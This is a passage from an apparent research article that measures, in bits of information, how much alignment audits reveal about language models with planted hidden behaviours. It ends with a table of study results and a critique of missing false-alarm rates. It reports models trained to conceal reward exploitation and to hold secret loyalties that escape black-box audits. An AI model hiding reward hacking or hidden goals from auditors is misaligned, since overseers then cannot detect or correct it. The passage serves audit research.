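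| Cywiński and colleagues, secret word | Open | Text | One refusal and one added sample | 7.2% | Undefined |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Open | Text | A long investigation, ten guesses | 58.0% | Undefined |
| Kane and colleagues | 5, even | Fine-tuning | One training run per candidate | 4 of 5 models | About 2 bits |
| *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, loyalty not named | Open | Text | 30 replies | 0% | Undefined |

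One well-known result can't be converted into these measures. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal that it was exploiting flaws in its reward system, and asked four teams of people to find out what was wrong with it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three teams succeeded. Because the teams studied only one model, there is no prior to compare this result with. Three successes out of four are also compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 95%.

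### What the audits leave out

None of these audits publishes a full table of guesses for each true value, which would let readers calculate leakage under any prior. Few auditors state probabilities either, and without them readers can only bound mutual information using Fano's inequality, which also requires a list of candidates.

A more serious omission is the false-alarm rate. All 56 models in *AuditBench* have a planted behaviour, and the investigator is told this in its instructions. The investigator's success rate therefore doesn't measure whether it could tell a model with a hidden behaviour from one without.

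*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes models with no planted behaviour. An auditor with no list of candidates read sampled answers and either described a hidden behaviour or concluded that there was none. From three answers, it gave an exact or partly correct description of *AuditBench* behaviours 38% of the time. But when the auditor read 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model whose instructions forbade it to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no hidden behaviour in only 8% of cases. It usually described a nonexistent goal of keeping users engaged. Under two other instructions to the Llama model, the auditor was correct about half the time.

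These rates limit how much the auditor's verdict can reveal. If the auditor always reported a behaviour when there was one, but was correct on the ordinary model only 8% of the time, the column maxima of the verdict's channel would add up to 1 + 0.08, for a min-capacity of 0.11 bits. At the best rate on the ordinary model, 53%, the min-capacity would be 0.61 bits. The answers themselves may contain more information, but under the first instruction, someone who hears only whether the auditor found a hidden behaviour can multiply their chance of a correct guess by at most 1.08, whatever the prior.
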